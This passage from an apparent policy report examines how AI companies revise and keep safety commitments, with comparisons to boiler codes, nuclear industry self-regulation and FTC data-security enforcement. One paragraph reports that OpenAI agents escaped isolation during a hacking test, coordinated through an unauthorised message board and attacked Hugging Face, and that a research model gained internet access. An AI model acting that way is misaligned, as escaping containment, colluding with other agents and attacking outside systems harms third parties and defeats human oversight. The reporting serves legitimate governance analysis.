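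In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way such practices spread. He says he asked recruits who had joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they had turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but his account fits DiMaggio and Powell's theory that professionals carry practices between employers. This approach probably works best for practices that researchers admire and that do not cost much.

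OpenAI made its rules stricter after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. From 20 September to 1 October, the company halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

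That November, OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

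These rules are more specific than most of what the frameworks contain. An auditor could time the 35 seconds or check whether a training computer can reach the internet. The rules also apply to models during training, which is when the agents escaped, whereas early frameworks focused on release. But OpenAI wrote them under unusual pressure, and its first pause did not prevent the September incident. SB 53 would make the rules enforceable only if OpenAI included them in the framework it publishes under that law.

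### Telling learning from retreat

Weakening a commitment can improve it, for example by dropping a useless test. A revision looks more like learning when the company identifies a fault in the old rule and replaces the rule with something that serves the same purpose. The timing is also informative, because a company has more reason to find fault with a rule that is about to become burdensome.

Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months, but in October 2024 it extended the interval to six, probably because of what it had learned from experience. The company said the shorter interval had pushed staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly. It also disclosed that it had missed its latest deadline by three days, a trivial breach that outsiders might never have noticed.

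A change in May 2025 is harder to classify. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it activated it, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic explained that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick the model than to steal it, and that few employees would be capable of the theft. This may well be true, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just when Anthropic had to meet it.

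The clearest sign of weakening is Anthropic's change to its thresholds for automating AI research. Under version 2.2 of its framework, a model would reach the lower of two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and kept only the higher one, which requires AI to compress two years of progress into one. For example, if AI systems normally became nine times as capable each year on some measure of computing power and efficiency, they would have to become 81 times as capable in one year to reach it.

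Anthropic has since adjusted the remaining threshold. In April it clarified that progress in AI had to double, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress level. Anthropic explained each change, and the idea is plainly hard to define. It also kept doing some of the work that the old threshold would have required. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a long section on misaligned models. But Anthropic replaced its duty to show that it had reduced the risks with a duty to describe them.

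Other changes since version 3.0 have mostly been small, and some strengthened oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic must now disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report. But it must show the complete report to only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. Version 3.4, from July, was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

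In November Anthropic announced that it had met the higher threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing in which the company based this claim on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said that this model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. But outside review depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether the announcement makes a review compulsory. METR has already reviewed part of one report, though no review was required.

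Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, the company had withdrawn its promise to hold back models in this way, and Amodei still considers a pause in AI development itself infeasible and undesirable. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework requires it to delay a highly capable model only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they all have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Otherwise, it can end the pause whenever it decides that its own safeguards are good enough.

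## Do companies do what the norms say?

Anthropic's pause in November 2026 went further than its framework required. Companies can also do less than they promise, and outsiders often can't tell whether they have, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Even so, several groups have tried to compare what many organisations do with what they promised or what the law requires.

### Eight promises to the White House

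The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments that seven AI companies made in July 2023. These went well beyond red-teaming and safety reports. The White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, acknowledged that there was no defined recourse if a company fell short, according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that officials also admitted some companies were already doing part of what they promised.

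Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold at the signatory's own best model instead of the industry frontier, so a new signatory could not exempt a model merely because a rival had a stronger one.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies. A company got a point if it had published enough to show it had done what the item described. The researchers used only material the companies had released by the end of 2024, before Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

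| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publish reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models, using insiders and outsiders | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
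| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

Companies scored 53 per cent on average, ranging from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, then settled the rest with the other two. Since companies met about half the items, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Many of the scores must have been close calls, which Wang and colleagues blame largely on the vague wording of the commitments. One commitment, for example, includes "protecting children" without any indication of what a company has to do. Meta got that point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

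The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, seems at least as good an explanation. Six of the first seven signatories belong to it, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, which is typical of the second group. Inflection's score is weak evidence, though, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. The Forum's members are also among the largest developers, so their scores may reflect their resources more than anything the Forum did.

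### What silence proves

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting them. The average score was 17 per cent, or 23 per cent if Palantir gets full marks, as it does in one of the paper's tables but not in its text. Anthropic was the only AI developer to disclose a programme for detecting insider threats.

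A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, the sixth, promised public reports, and a company has good reason not to publish details of its security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company had disclosed each of the three security measures they looked for. Other companies could probably disclose as much without making their weights easier to steal.

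How much silence reveals depends on the promise. Let *k* be the share of companies that keep a promise and *v* the chance that a company that keeps it publishes proof. If companies that break the promise publish nothing, the chance that a silent company has kept it is

*k*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *kv*).

Suppose that half of all companies keep each promise. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws has to advertise the reward, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for keeping one secret. So *v*, the chance that a company keeping the promise shows public evidence of it, might be 95 per cent for rewards. There would then be only a 5 per cent chance that a silent company had kept the promise. For an insider-threat programme, *v* might be 20 per cent, and the chance would be 44 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the low score for rewards, on which eight companies scored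 zero, is more worrying than the even lower score for security.

Some zeros may also mean that a commitment did not apply, since several signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. But for the commitment to mark audio and images, companies with no models that generate them received full scores. This inflates the 92 per cent average only slightly, because the eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment.

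The companies' own accounts aren't enough to show whether they follow the norms. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for its reward programme without saying whether the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that matches each of its commitments to the actions it has taken, which outsiders can at least check.

### A law that lets employers decide whether it applies

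A binding law can produce the same uncertainty. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must post the results online and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio can still comply.

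The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use identical software and give its score 40 per cent of the weight. If the first gives the interview 35 per cent and the CV 25 per cent, it needs an audit, because the score counts most. If the second gives the interview 45 per cent, it doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the tool is covered. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that even when an employer accepts that it is covered, the rules leave the auditor to decide how to examine the software and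 what evidence to collect.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each search. Among 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 with a published audit and 13 with a notice, including 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

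The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Where the researchers found no audit, the employer might not use such software, might believe its software falls outside the law, might have hidden the audit deep in its website, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders who can count the employers that comply still cannot tell which of the others the law covers. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York.

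Employers may be withholding unfavorable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer, for unknown reasons, had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search. Employers have an incentive to withhold low ratios because, although they do not breach Local Law 144, they are useful evidence for anyone suing for discrimination. The fine for not posting an audit can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but the city relied on complaints to find violations, and an applicant who can't tell whether a tool is covered has little basis for a complaint.

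New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. These were only possible violations, but they make it harder to believe that the law simply didn't apply to most employers without an audit. They also suggest that the city found so few partly because it didn't look hard enough.

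Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of DiNapoli's recommendations. The review also criticised how the department handled complaints and how little it investigated on its own initiative. Improving both would help, but whether a tool needs an audit would still depend on how much weight the employer says it gives the result. Wright and colleagues would make the law depend on what the tool does instead, so that any software that reduces applicants to a score needs an audit.

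### Scorecards for the leading developers

The best-known regular check on frontier developers is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for systems that humans might not be able to control), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

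The table compares the overall scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 0.33 |

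Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower the second time. The top companies' scores changed too little to mean much, although a loss of 0.03 points lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ to C. Scores at the bottom fell further. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had already reported the institute's description of a growing divide between the top three companies and the rest. The gap between the two groups' averages then grew from about 1.3 points to 1.5, mainly because xAI and DeepSeek did worse.

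Part of the decline may come from how the institute graded companies. It added two indicators on current harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. These do not explain the top three companies' results, because none of them got a lower grade for current harms than before. For the first time, xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire, so the experts had less information about it. Participation still rose overall, according to the Future of Life Institute, from three of seven companies by July 2025 to five of nine a year later.

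The Index only partly measures conduct. Companies earn points for publishing a framework, and even for signing the Seoul commitments, so they can raise their scores by making promises as well as by keeping them. The institute also has to assume that official company reports are true, and companies disclose so little about how they protect model weights that it does not try to grade this.

Some of the experts' comments do concern conduct, and they are mostly unfavourable. No company had run a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model helped people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model. The experts also found that several companies' treatment of whistleblowers did not match their policies. For example, Meta's written policy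 was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred a former insider from criticising it.

Mistral objected to its last place, telling Axios that the Index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add the safety controls that suit them (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection is fair for safeguards at the time of use, since Mistral cannot impose them on someone else's computer, but weak for testing and disclosure, which Mistral fully controls before release. As Axios points out, the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which backed SB 53. Their views probably make the grades harsher, but are less likely to affect the order of the companies.

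The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker has a narrower scope. It covers whether the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments did what they had promised by the deadline. In February 2025 the Midas Project found that most had not met every part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta, xAI and Mistral were among those that fell short. Meta had published a framework by then and xAI had published a draft, so publishing a document was not enough to count as keeping the promise.

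### Which promises companies keep

Companies may be more likely to keep promises that are easy to keep and visible to outsiders, but the study of the White House commitments can test only the effect of ease. Wang and colleagues counted a promise as kept only when they found public evidence, so visible promises were bound to score better, whatever companies did in private. The effect of ease can be tested by comparing promises that are about equally visible.

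| Promise | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Describe what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| List inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Have outsiders red-team the model | 8 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for every risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies published descriptions of capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations, even though a company could put both in the same public report. Descriptions take almost no effort and double as advertising, whereas evaluations take real work and may embarrass the company. Similarly, every company got the point for joining a forum because all of them belonged to the same government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

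Cost alone does not explain which promises companies keep. Helping citizens understand AI should be inexpensive and good for a company's image, yet no company earned the point for it, perhaps because no one knew what would count. Marking AI-generated images takes engineering work, yet nearly all the companies that make image and audio models did it. Most of them help run an industry coalition that maintains a technical standard for such labels, so they knew what to build and could expect their competitors to build it too. Companies sometimes keep expensive promises without a shared standard, as Anthropic did when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025.

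The New York audits suggest that compliance also depends on the legal risk of disclosure. Posting a report that an employer has already paid for costs little and is easy for outsiders to see, but some employers would rather risk the fine than hand evidence to a plaintiff. A frontier developer with a worrying test result faces a similar choice. Companies therefore seem most likely to keep a promise when it is clear what they have to do and the result will not hurt them. The promises that would do most to prevent a catastrophe, such as testing for every serious danger and protecting model weights, are expensive and can produce bad news, and outsiders have the least evidence about whether companies keep them.

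## When have industry norms grown stricter in other technologies?

Like frontier developers today, American boiler makers, nuclear operators and companies that hold personal data had safety measures that were costly and hard to check. Accepted practice in each industry became stricter over time, but it is harder to show how much the stricter norms improved safety.

### Steam boilers

Nineteenth-century American factories ran on steam, and their boilers often exploded. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) reports more than 2,000 explosions between 1880 and 1890 but cites no source. Congress had regulated steamboat boilers since 1838 but left factory boilers to the states. At the start of the twentieth century, no state had a legal code for them, according to *Engineering History*, published by the American Society of Mechanical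 Engineers (ASME). Factory owners regularly turned up the pressure to get more work out of a boiler.

Insurers and engineers filled part of the gap. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent its own engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, and it lost money if they missed a bad one. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, the society began in 1880 and was considering uniform ways to test boilers by 1885. But an owner could go without insurance and buy from a maker that ignored the engineers.

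In March 1905 the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, fired up an old boiler while its newer one was off for maintenance, according to the New England Historical Society. The old boiler exploded and shot up through three floors and the roof. The building collapsed and caught fire, and the disaster killed 58 people and injured 117. Engineers blamed a crack hidden where two plates of the boiler's shell overlapped. Inspectors could seldom see such cracks, so makers had to build boilers differently rather than rely on better inspection alone.

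Massachusetts then got a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. One ASME history credits the state with setting up the board and another credits ASME itself, so it is unclear how far officials led the effort. The rules were short and definite; for example, they limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch. They were mostly prescriptive, in Coglianese and Lazer's terms.

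Other states could write different rules, and a manufacturer that sold across the country might then have to build a different boiler for each. In 1911 Edward Meier, ASME's president and the head of a boiler company, proposed a single code. ASME gave the work to volunteers from manufacturers, users, government agencies and other groups, under a chairman who had served on the Massachusetts board. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, was one book of 114 pages. According to ASME, the code now fills 28 books, 12 of which cover parts for nuclear power plants.

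The ASME code was only advice until a state adopted it, and states did so one at a time over several decades. In 1919 the states' chief inspectors formed a National Board, which made it easier for one state to accept a boiler that another had inspected. Manufacturers wanted uniformity for commercial reasons, but states could still require more than the code did, which the draft federal AI bill would not allow.

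ASME says the code contributed significantly to public safety, and boiler explosions became rare in the following decades even though steam pressures rose. The code very probably saved lives, but there is no reliable figure for how many. Early counts often grouped burst tubes with explosions that destroyed buildings, and they seldom included the number of boilers in use. It is also hard to separate the code's effect from the effects of better steelmaking and of many factories replacing their steam engines with electric motors.

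### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had detailed rules for equipment but paid much less attention to how utilities trained operators or learned from mishaps. In the accident, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced a similar fault and closed off the leak in time, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

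The nuclear power industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had set up, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO's teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant and report to its chief executive. By the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

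The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) rates each plant but keeps the ratings from the public. Once a year it gathers the chief executives in a closed session and shows them a ranking from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A ranking gives companies more reason to keep improving than a pass mark would, because one of them always comes last. The ratings also affect the premiums set by Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together and which requires its members to belong to INPO.

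Utilities accepted this because an accident at one plant could ruin all of them. Another Three Mile Island might have turned the public against nuclear power altogether. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared risk. Since 1975, federal law has also required all reactor operators to contribute if an accident at any plant does more damage than the owner's insurance covers.

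An example with invented figures shows why shared losses can support a stricter norm. Suppose there are 26 utilities, and a precaution costs each of them $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident at its plants by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost the utility that had it $2 billion and each of the other 25 utilities $200 million. The precaution reduces a utility's own expected losses by only $2 million a year, so no utility would take it alone. But it also reduces the other utilities' expected losses by a total of $5 million. If all 26 take the precaution, each pays $5 million a year and avoids $7 million in expected losses.

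In general, let *q* be the reduction in the chance of an accident, *D* the loss to the utility that has it, *d* the loss to each other utility, *n* the number of utilities and *c* the cost of the precaution. The industry gains from a common rule that no member would follow on its own when

*qD* < *c* < *q*(*D* + (*n* − 1)*d*).

Each utility would still do best if the others paid and it didn't. In the example, a utility that skipped the precaution would avoid $5 million in expected losses at no cost, compared with a net gain of $2 million if it took part. Shared losses therefore give an industry a reason to write a strict rule, but the industry also needs inspections and a way to punish members who break it.

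American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Unplanned emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. These are indirect measures of safety, though a plant that keeps breaking down is unlikely to be safe. Much of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when competition in electricity markets gave owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running, so INPO was not responsible for all of it.

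### Who deserves the credit?

INPO's secrecy makes it hard to separate its influence from other causes. A consumer group sued for reports that INPO had given to the NRC in confidence, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. INPO argues, plausibly, that plant staff speak more freely when their words stay private. But outsiders cannot check whether plants with poor ratings later had more accidents, or whether a low rating led a utility to change.

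The other difficulty is that the NRC could always intervene. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO followed with a severe report on the utility's management, and the company's president and chief executive both left in 1988. Peer pressure seems to have worked there only after the NRC had closed the plant.

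Some critics give INPO even less credit. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces any safety culture in the industry to anti-nuclear protesters, who learned enough engineering to find particular faults. It also credits the tighter regulation and enforcement that followed the accident, which it argues Congress turned against in the 1990s. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made similar complaints about the NRC at the time. Its 1996 report, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that utilities had yet to make, at 62 or more plants. The NRC had declared some of these issues resolved as early as 1978.

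If the NRC did weaken in the 1990s, the plants' improving performance then is some evidence that INPO or the electricity market helped. However, neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a near-disaster at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

Most likely, INPO raised standards above the legal minimum, while the NRC made it dangerous for a utility to ignore INPO. INPO's leaders presented their record to the commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill as a success for self-regulation, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, was interested in a similar body for the oil industry but said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

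### Data security and the duty not to be unfair

The legal duty behind American data security was even vaguer than the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 banned "unfair methods of competition", and in 1938 Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Legislators deliberately left "unfair" undefined because they expected companies to invent new abuses as fast as a statute could list the old ones. The legal test for unfairness, added in 1994, does not mention passwords or encryption. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

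In the late 1990s, the FTC began holding companies to the promises in their own privacy policies, much as SB 53 now holds AI developers to their frameworks. In 2005 it began to treat poor security as unfair in itself. Nearly every case ended in a settlement, so judges decided very little. But lawyers studied the settlements closely, and *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) argues that the settlements together worked like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case.

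Solove and Hartzog listed the failures that the FTC had objected to. Companies had stored data without encryption, used common passwords, left known weaknesses unfixed, kept information they no longer needed and thrown records into unsecured dumpsters. Some had not trained their staff, and one had no system for outsiders to report flaws. A company's lawyer could use the list to work out what minimum precautions to take.

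The vague law produced specific expectations partly because security experts already agreed on many of the basics. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that he could hardly think of a case in which the company had a serious argument that it met industry norms. The FTC was therefore holding careless firms to the practices of more careful ones, as Learned Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*. This approach makes the worst performers improve but puts little pressure on the best. Solove and Hartzog found no comparably specific standard for privacy, where experts disagree about how companies should obtain consent and use data.

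Solove and Hartzog found that, if anything, privacy policies became vaguer over the same period, as lawyers removed wording that could bind their clients. The norm still grew stricter because the FTC looked beyond companies' general promises and examined what they had done. A regulator that enforced only the exact wording would have rewarded the vaguest policies, and that risk exists under SB 53.

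Critics deny that this was common law. The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law”* argues that the FTC's procedures differ so much from ordinary litigation that its 50-odd settlements probably produced different rules from those courts would have made. The objection is fair, since a company may settle a weak case to avoid years of legal costs, and no court then tests the FTC's reasoning. But it bears more on whether the norms were right than on whether companies took notice of them. Privacy professionals clearly took notice. Their professional association, the IAPP, drew compliance guidelines from 50 cases in *What FTC Enforcement Actions Teach Us* (2018).

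### Two courts consider vagueness

The hotel company Wyndham was one of the few companies that fought the FTC. According to the FTC, hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the system's developer. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it which security practices the law required.

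In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit rejected that argument. It held that Wyndham only had to be able to foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline but said this one was not. The FTC had accused Wyndham of having no firewall at critical points and no encryption for some customer files, so the court did not have to decide how strong a firewall or how much encryption was enough. The judges added that the risk of liability should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham after the second attack.

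The judges thought that the FTC's 2007 guidebook and its complaints against other companies would have helped Wyndham to see the danger. But they agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's settlement orders were "of little use" for working out what the law required, because the companies admitted no liability and the orders dealt with future conduct. This qualifies Solove and Hartzog's argument. The settlements were influential because lawyers chose to follow them, even though they did not bind courts.

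A medical laboratory, LabMD, had more success against the FTC three years later. A music-sharing program on its billing manager's computer, installed against company policy, had exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order because it did not require the company to do, or stop doing, anything specific.

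The Eleventh Circuit explained the problem with an imaginary hearing. The FTC complains that LabMD has left out some measure, *x*. An expert for the FTC testifies that any reasonable programme includes *x*, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD disagrees. The judge cannot tell from the order who is right. If the judge sides with the FTC anyway, the agency can return to demand *y* and then *z*, until the court is in effect managing the business. The Eleventh Circuit thought this especially unfair because each violation could cost LabMD up to $41,484, or that much for every day it continued.

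The two rulings are compatible. A commentary on the TeachPrivacy blog notes that the Eleventh Circuit avoided a conflict with *Wyndham* by assuming, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's security had been unfair. A company can be liable under a vague law for plainly bad conduct, but an order backed by penalties must specify what the company has to do. An American agency that ordered an AI developer to adopt "adequate" safeguards could therefore lose in court because its order was too vague.

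The FTC's loss in the LabMD case seems to have made the norm more definite. In January 2020 the FTC announced that its new data security orders were more specific, and cited the ruling as one of the reasons. The orders typically listed safeguards such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption, and required a senior officer to certify every year that the company had complied.

### Did ambiguity make companies more careful?

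In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that vague privacy law could strengthen the position of people inside a company who took privacy seriously. They interviewed American chief privacy officers whom other professionals had named as leaders in the field. The officers worried about the FTC, campaigners, the press and their customers, and these pressures had shifted attention from notices and consent forms towards preventing uses of data that customers would not expect.

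Their book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), extends the comparison to Europe. Corporate privacy management was strongest in the United States and Germany, where regulation was more ambiguous. In France and Spain, where rules were more detailed, companies tended to adopt compliance procedures that had less influence on the rest of the business. This is probably because a company with a detailed rulebook can give the work to a junior lawyer, while one with an open-ended duty needs somebody senior to judge what regulators and the public will accept.

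Ari Waldman reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance software, and he watched demonstrations of their products. He argues that privacy law is undergoing the legal endogeneity that Edelman described, with training, audits and paper trails standing in for real protection. Ambiguity lets compliance staff redefine the law as a way to reduce the company's risk. Clear rules do not necessarily help, because many only require a procedure, and software can produce the paperwork for it.

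Some practitioners disagree with Waldman. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), one specialist called it "a false conclusion" to think privacy assessments weren't working. Waldman acknowledges that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers, but thinks they face stronger forces in their companies.

Both accounts may be right about different companies. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers with a high reputation, so their findings show what an ambiguous law can achieve at companies with a strong privacy officer, but much less about companies without one. Waldman studied the engineers and software vendors who put policies into practice. He did so nearly a decade later, when laws in Europe and California had given companies a reason to buy compliance services on a large scale. Measuring whether companies misused less personal data would settle the argument, but neither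 project did this.

The compliance model has nevertheless spread into legislation. Waldman's later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, notes that American policymakers proposed more than 50 comprehensive privacy laws in three years, most of which combined individual rights with internal compliance. As with SB 53, legislators wrote into their bills what companies were already used to doing.

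### The conditions behind stricter norms

Four conditions recur in these histories, but no industry had all of them in full.

| Condition | Boilers | Nuclear power | Data security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible accidents | Yes | Yes, though INPO's reports are secret | Partly, since a theft can go unnoticed |
| Losses shared across the industry | Little | Yes | Little |
| Regular inspection | By insurers, then states | By INPO and the NRC | Mostly after a settlement |
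| Credible regulator | Only after states adopted rules | Yes, with lapses | Yes, with limited powers |

Of the conditions for stricter norms, shared losses were the weakest for boilers. The Brockton explosion did not close other shoe factories or bankrupt other boiler makers. But boiler makers shared an interest in selling the same product in every state, and the law supplied the remaining incentive. Unlike the other two industries, they could also use a pressure test to check whether a product was sound, rather than rely on its paperwork.

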